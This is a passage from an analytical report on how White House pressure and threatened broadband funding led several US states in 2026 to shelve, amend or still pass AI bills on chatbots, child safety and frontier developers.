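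Six Louisiana legislators confirmed in late March that they were shelving a total of seven AI bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Several said Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to. Rep. Vincent Cox, a Republican, said he dropped two of his own because "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money." Senate President Cameron Henry had spoken to the White House twice, and the radio station ALT 92.3 reported that he gave officials a list of bills so they could tell him which ones raised concerns. Louisiana, unlike Utah, asked the White House for its objections before deciding what to pass.

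Henry told the Illuminator, "We're passing child safety bills." The three AI bills that had reached a floor vote by then all dealt with sexual images of minors. But one of the shelved bills would have limited how chatbots interact with children, so Louisiana's leaders applied a narrower exception than the administration had promised.

In Missouri, two Republican senators stalled Joe Nicola's liability bill because they feared losing broadband money. Mitchell put the amount at almost $90 million, probably by mistake, since St. Joseph Post (2026) reported that $900 million of the state's allocation was left after its building plan. Nicola had answered that Texas passed an AI law without losing any funding. A week after he spoke to Alex Meyer, he was still waiting for a promised call with the White House's AI policy staff. The bill was blocked.

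In Virginia, Democrats controlled the legislature and no one has reported any contact with the White House, but concern about the broadband funding still helped stop AI bills. Del. Cliff Hayes, who chairs the House technology committee, said AI bills could not conflict with the state's data-privacy law, cost money that the budget did not provide, or endanger the funding. His committee postponed until 2027 bills on chatbots for minors and on health insurers' use of AI, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). One chatbot bill had passed the state Senate 39 to 1. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reported that Democrats tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills in all, partly over the funding.

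Hayes said in February that over $800 million was at stake. By May he had put the figure at $1.48 billion, in an interview for Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). That is roughly Virginia's entire allocation, but the order threatened only the money left after building costs, so his February figure is better. Even that figure is more than seven times the most Utah could have lost.

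The Utah memo also affected the debate in Virginia. Del. Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, had thought her chatbot bill was safe because the December order made an exception for child safety. After the White House opposed HB 286, she pointed to Utah and spoke of "the potential targeting of Virginia", according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). Her bill would probably have stalled anyway, given Hayes's tests, but her remarks are direct evidence that legislators elsewhere read the memo as a warning about their own bills.

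Some Virginia legislators doubted that the threat to federal funds was the real reason for postponing the bills. Sen. Saddam Salim, whose insurance bill was among those postponed, called the order a "smoke screen" for colleagues who preferred to move slowly. Hayes himself said many of the bills were premature and not technically sound. Such a threat can help a committee chair who wants to postpone bills for other reasons, much as the White House's opposition may have helped Perez.

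In Ohio, Rep. Thad Claggett showed a milder form of the same caution. His HB 469, which would deny AI systems legal personhood, had three hearings between October 21 and November 13, 2025, before the December order. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists no vote. He was still overhauling the bill in March, according to Axios. Claggett agreed in principle with a single national system for some AI rules but would not let Ohioans "be damaged by AI in criminals' hands" while he waited for one (Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws*). He planned to consult the White House only when he had a finished text, so he kept control of it for longer than Henry did in Louisiana.

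### Refusal in Utah, amendments in Tennessee

In February the White House called HB 286 unfixable. Eight weeks later it suggested a way to fix a very similar bill in Tennessee. Either the administration had changed its approach or it saw an important difference between the two bills.

The bills differed in which companies their child-safety duties covered. In HB 286, those duties applied only to large frontier developers that ran popular chatbots. Yager's bill applied them to any chatbot provider with at least $25 million in revenue, whether or not it built frontier models, and Storer's had a separate category for large chatbot providers. Yager could therefore delete the rules for frontier developers and still have a working chatbot bill. To do the same with HB 286, Fiefia would also have had to rewrite the definition of who was covered. That would have taken more drafting, but it was possible,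 since Utah's legislators wrote five substitutes for HB 438 in the same session.

The timing fits a change of method better. In both interventions reported in February, in Utah and Florida, the White House opposed the bills outright. In April, officials asked for deletions in Tennessee and raised specific objections in Missouri. The letter from Republican legislators to Trump, the billboards about Sacks and the White House's March 20 framework for Congress all came in between. The framework said states should remain free to protect children, and it gave officials a published policy they could use as a basis for editing state bills.

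Florida's case suggests that the content of the bills alone doesn't explain why the White House treated the states differently. MultiState concluded that the administration blocked California-style safety rules while letting states regulate companion chatbots. That fits Tennessee and Nebraska well, but the White House reportedly opposed Florida's bill even though it was mainly about chatbots and children.

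The evidence for a deliberate change is still limited. It comes from two states in February and two in April, and in late March Louisiana's governor was asking legislators to withdraw whole bills. The sponsors may also have behaved differently. Yager accepted the deletions on the day of the call, while Fiefia and the White House never reached an agreement. Officials may have offered Fiefia a similar deal that he refused, although Axios's source denied that they had proposed any changes.

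The administration seems to have changed its manner more than its aim. In Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, it intervened against a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans, and none of the three became law. The Tennessee amendment also suggests that Fiefia could have fixed HB 286 by dropping the half that dealt with catastrophic risk.

### States that passed AI laws anyway

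States continued to pass AI laws despite federal opposition. By June 14, states with new AI laws included Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon, according to Ground News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, a summary of an Associated Press report. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are Republican-led. The Next Web reported in April that legislators in 27 states had filed 78 bills on chatbot safety in the first two months of 2026.

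Utah also enacted AI legislation, although Bloomberg Government reported that the state's session had ended without any AI bills passing. HB 276 became law, and AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) counts nine AI-related bills signed in the state, including some on education and government oversight.

Most of these laws did not test the administration's position directly. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were returning with more targeted bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones as too hard on the industry. Colorado passed a new law but also repealed the one Trump had named in the December order. New York is the clearest case of a state going ahead with rules for frontier developers. Its governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March. The state's Democratic leaders had less reason than Utah's leaders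 to worry about displeasing Trump.

Bloomberg Government reported that Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, signed a bill limiting the use of automated systems to process health claims without human review. Legislators in Louisiana and Virginia had shelved bills on a similar subject for fear of losing broadband money. The Commerce Department had not said which laws it considered onerous, so each state had to guess which bills might put its funding at risk.

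### Limits of the comparison

All the contacts described here are known because a legislator, lobbyist or unnamed source talked about them. The table would omit a sponsor who quietly dropped a bill after a call from the White House. It would also omit one who heard objections but passed the bill anyway, since nobody would have had much reason to complain to a reporter. The known cases therefore probably make White House pressure look rarer and more successful than it was.

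Most state AI bills also fail without White House opposition. The Next Web counted 1,208 introduced in 2025 and 145 enacted, or about 12 percent, nearly all before Trump signed the December order. The bills in Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska and Florida had better prospects than most, because each had passed a committee or a full chamber by a wide margin. Even so, Florida's speaker had his own reasons to refuse, Virginia's committee chair thought many of the bills were badly drafted, and Tennessee's senators abandoned a bill after its sponsor had done what the White House asked.
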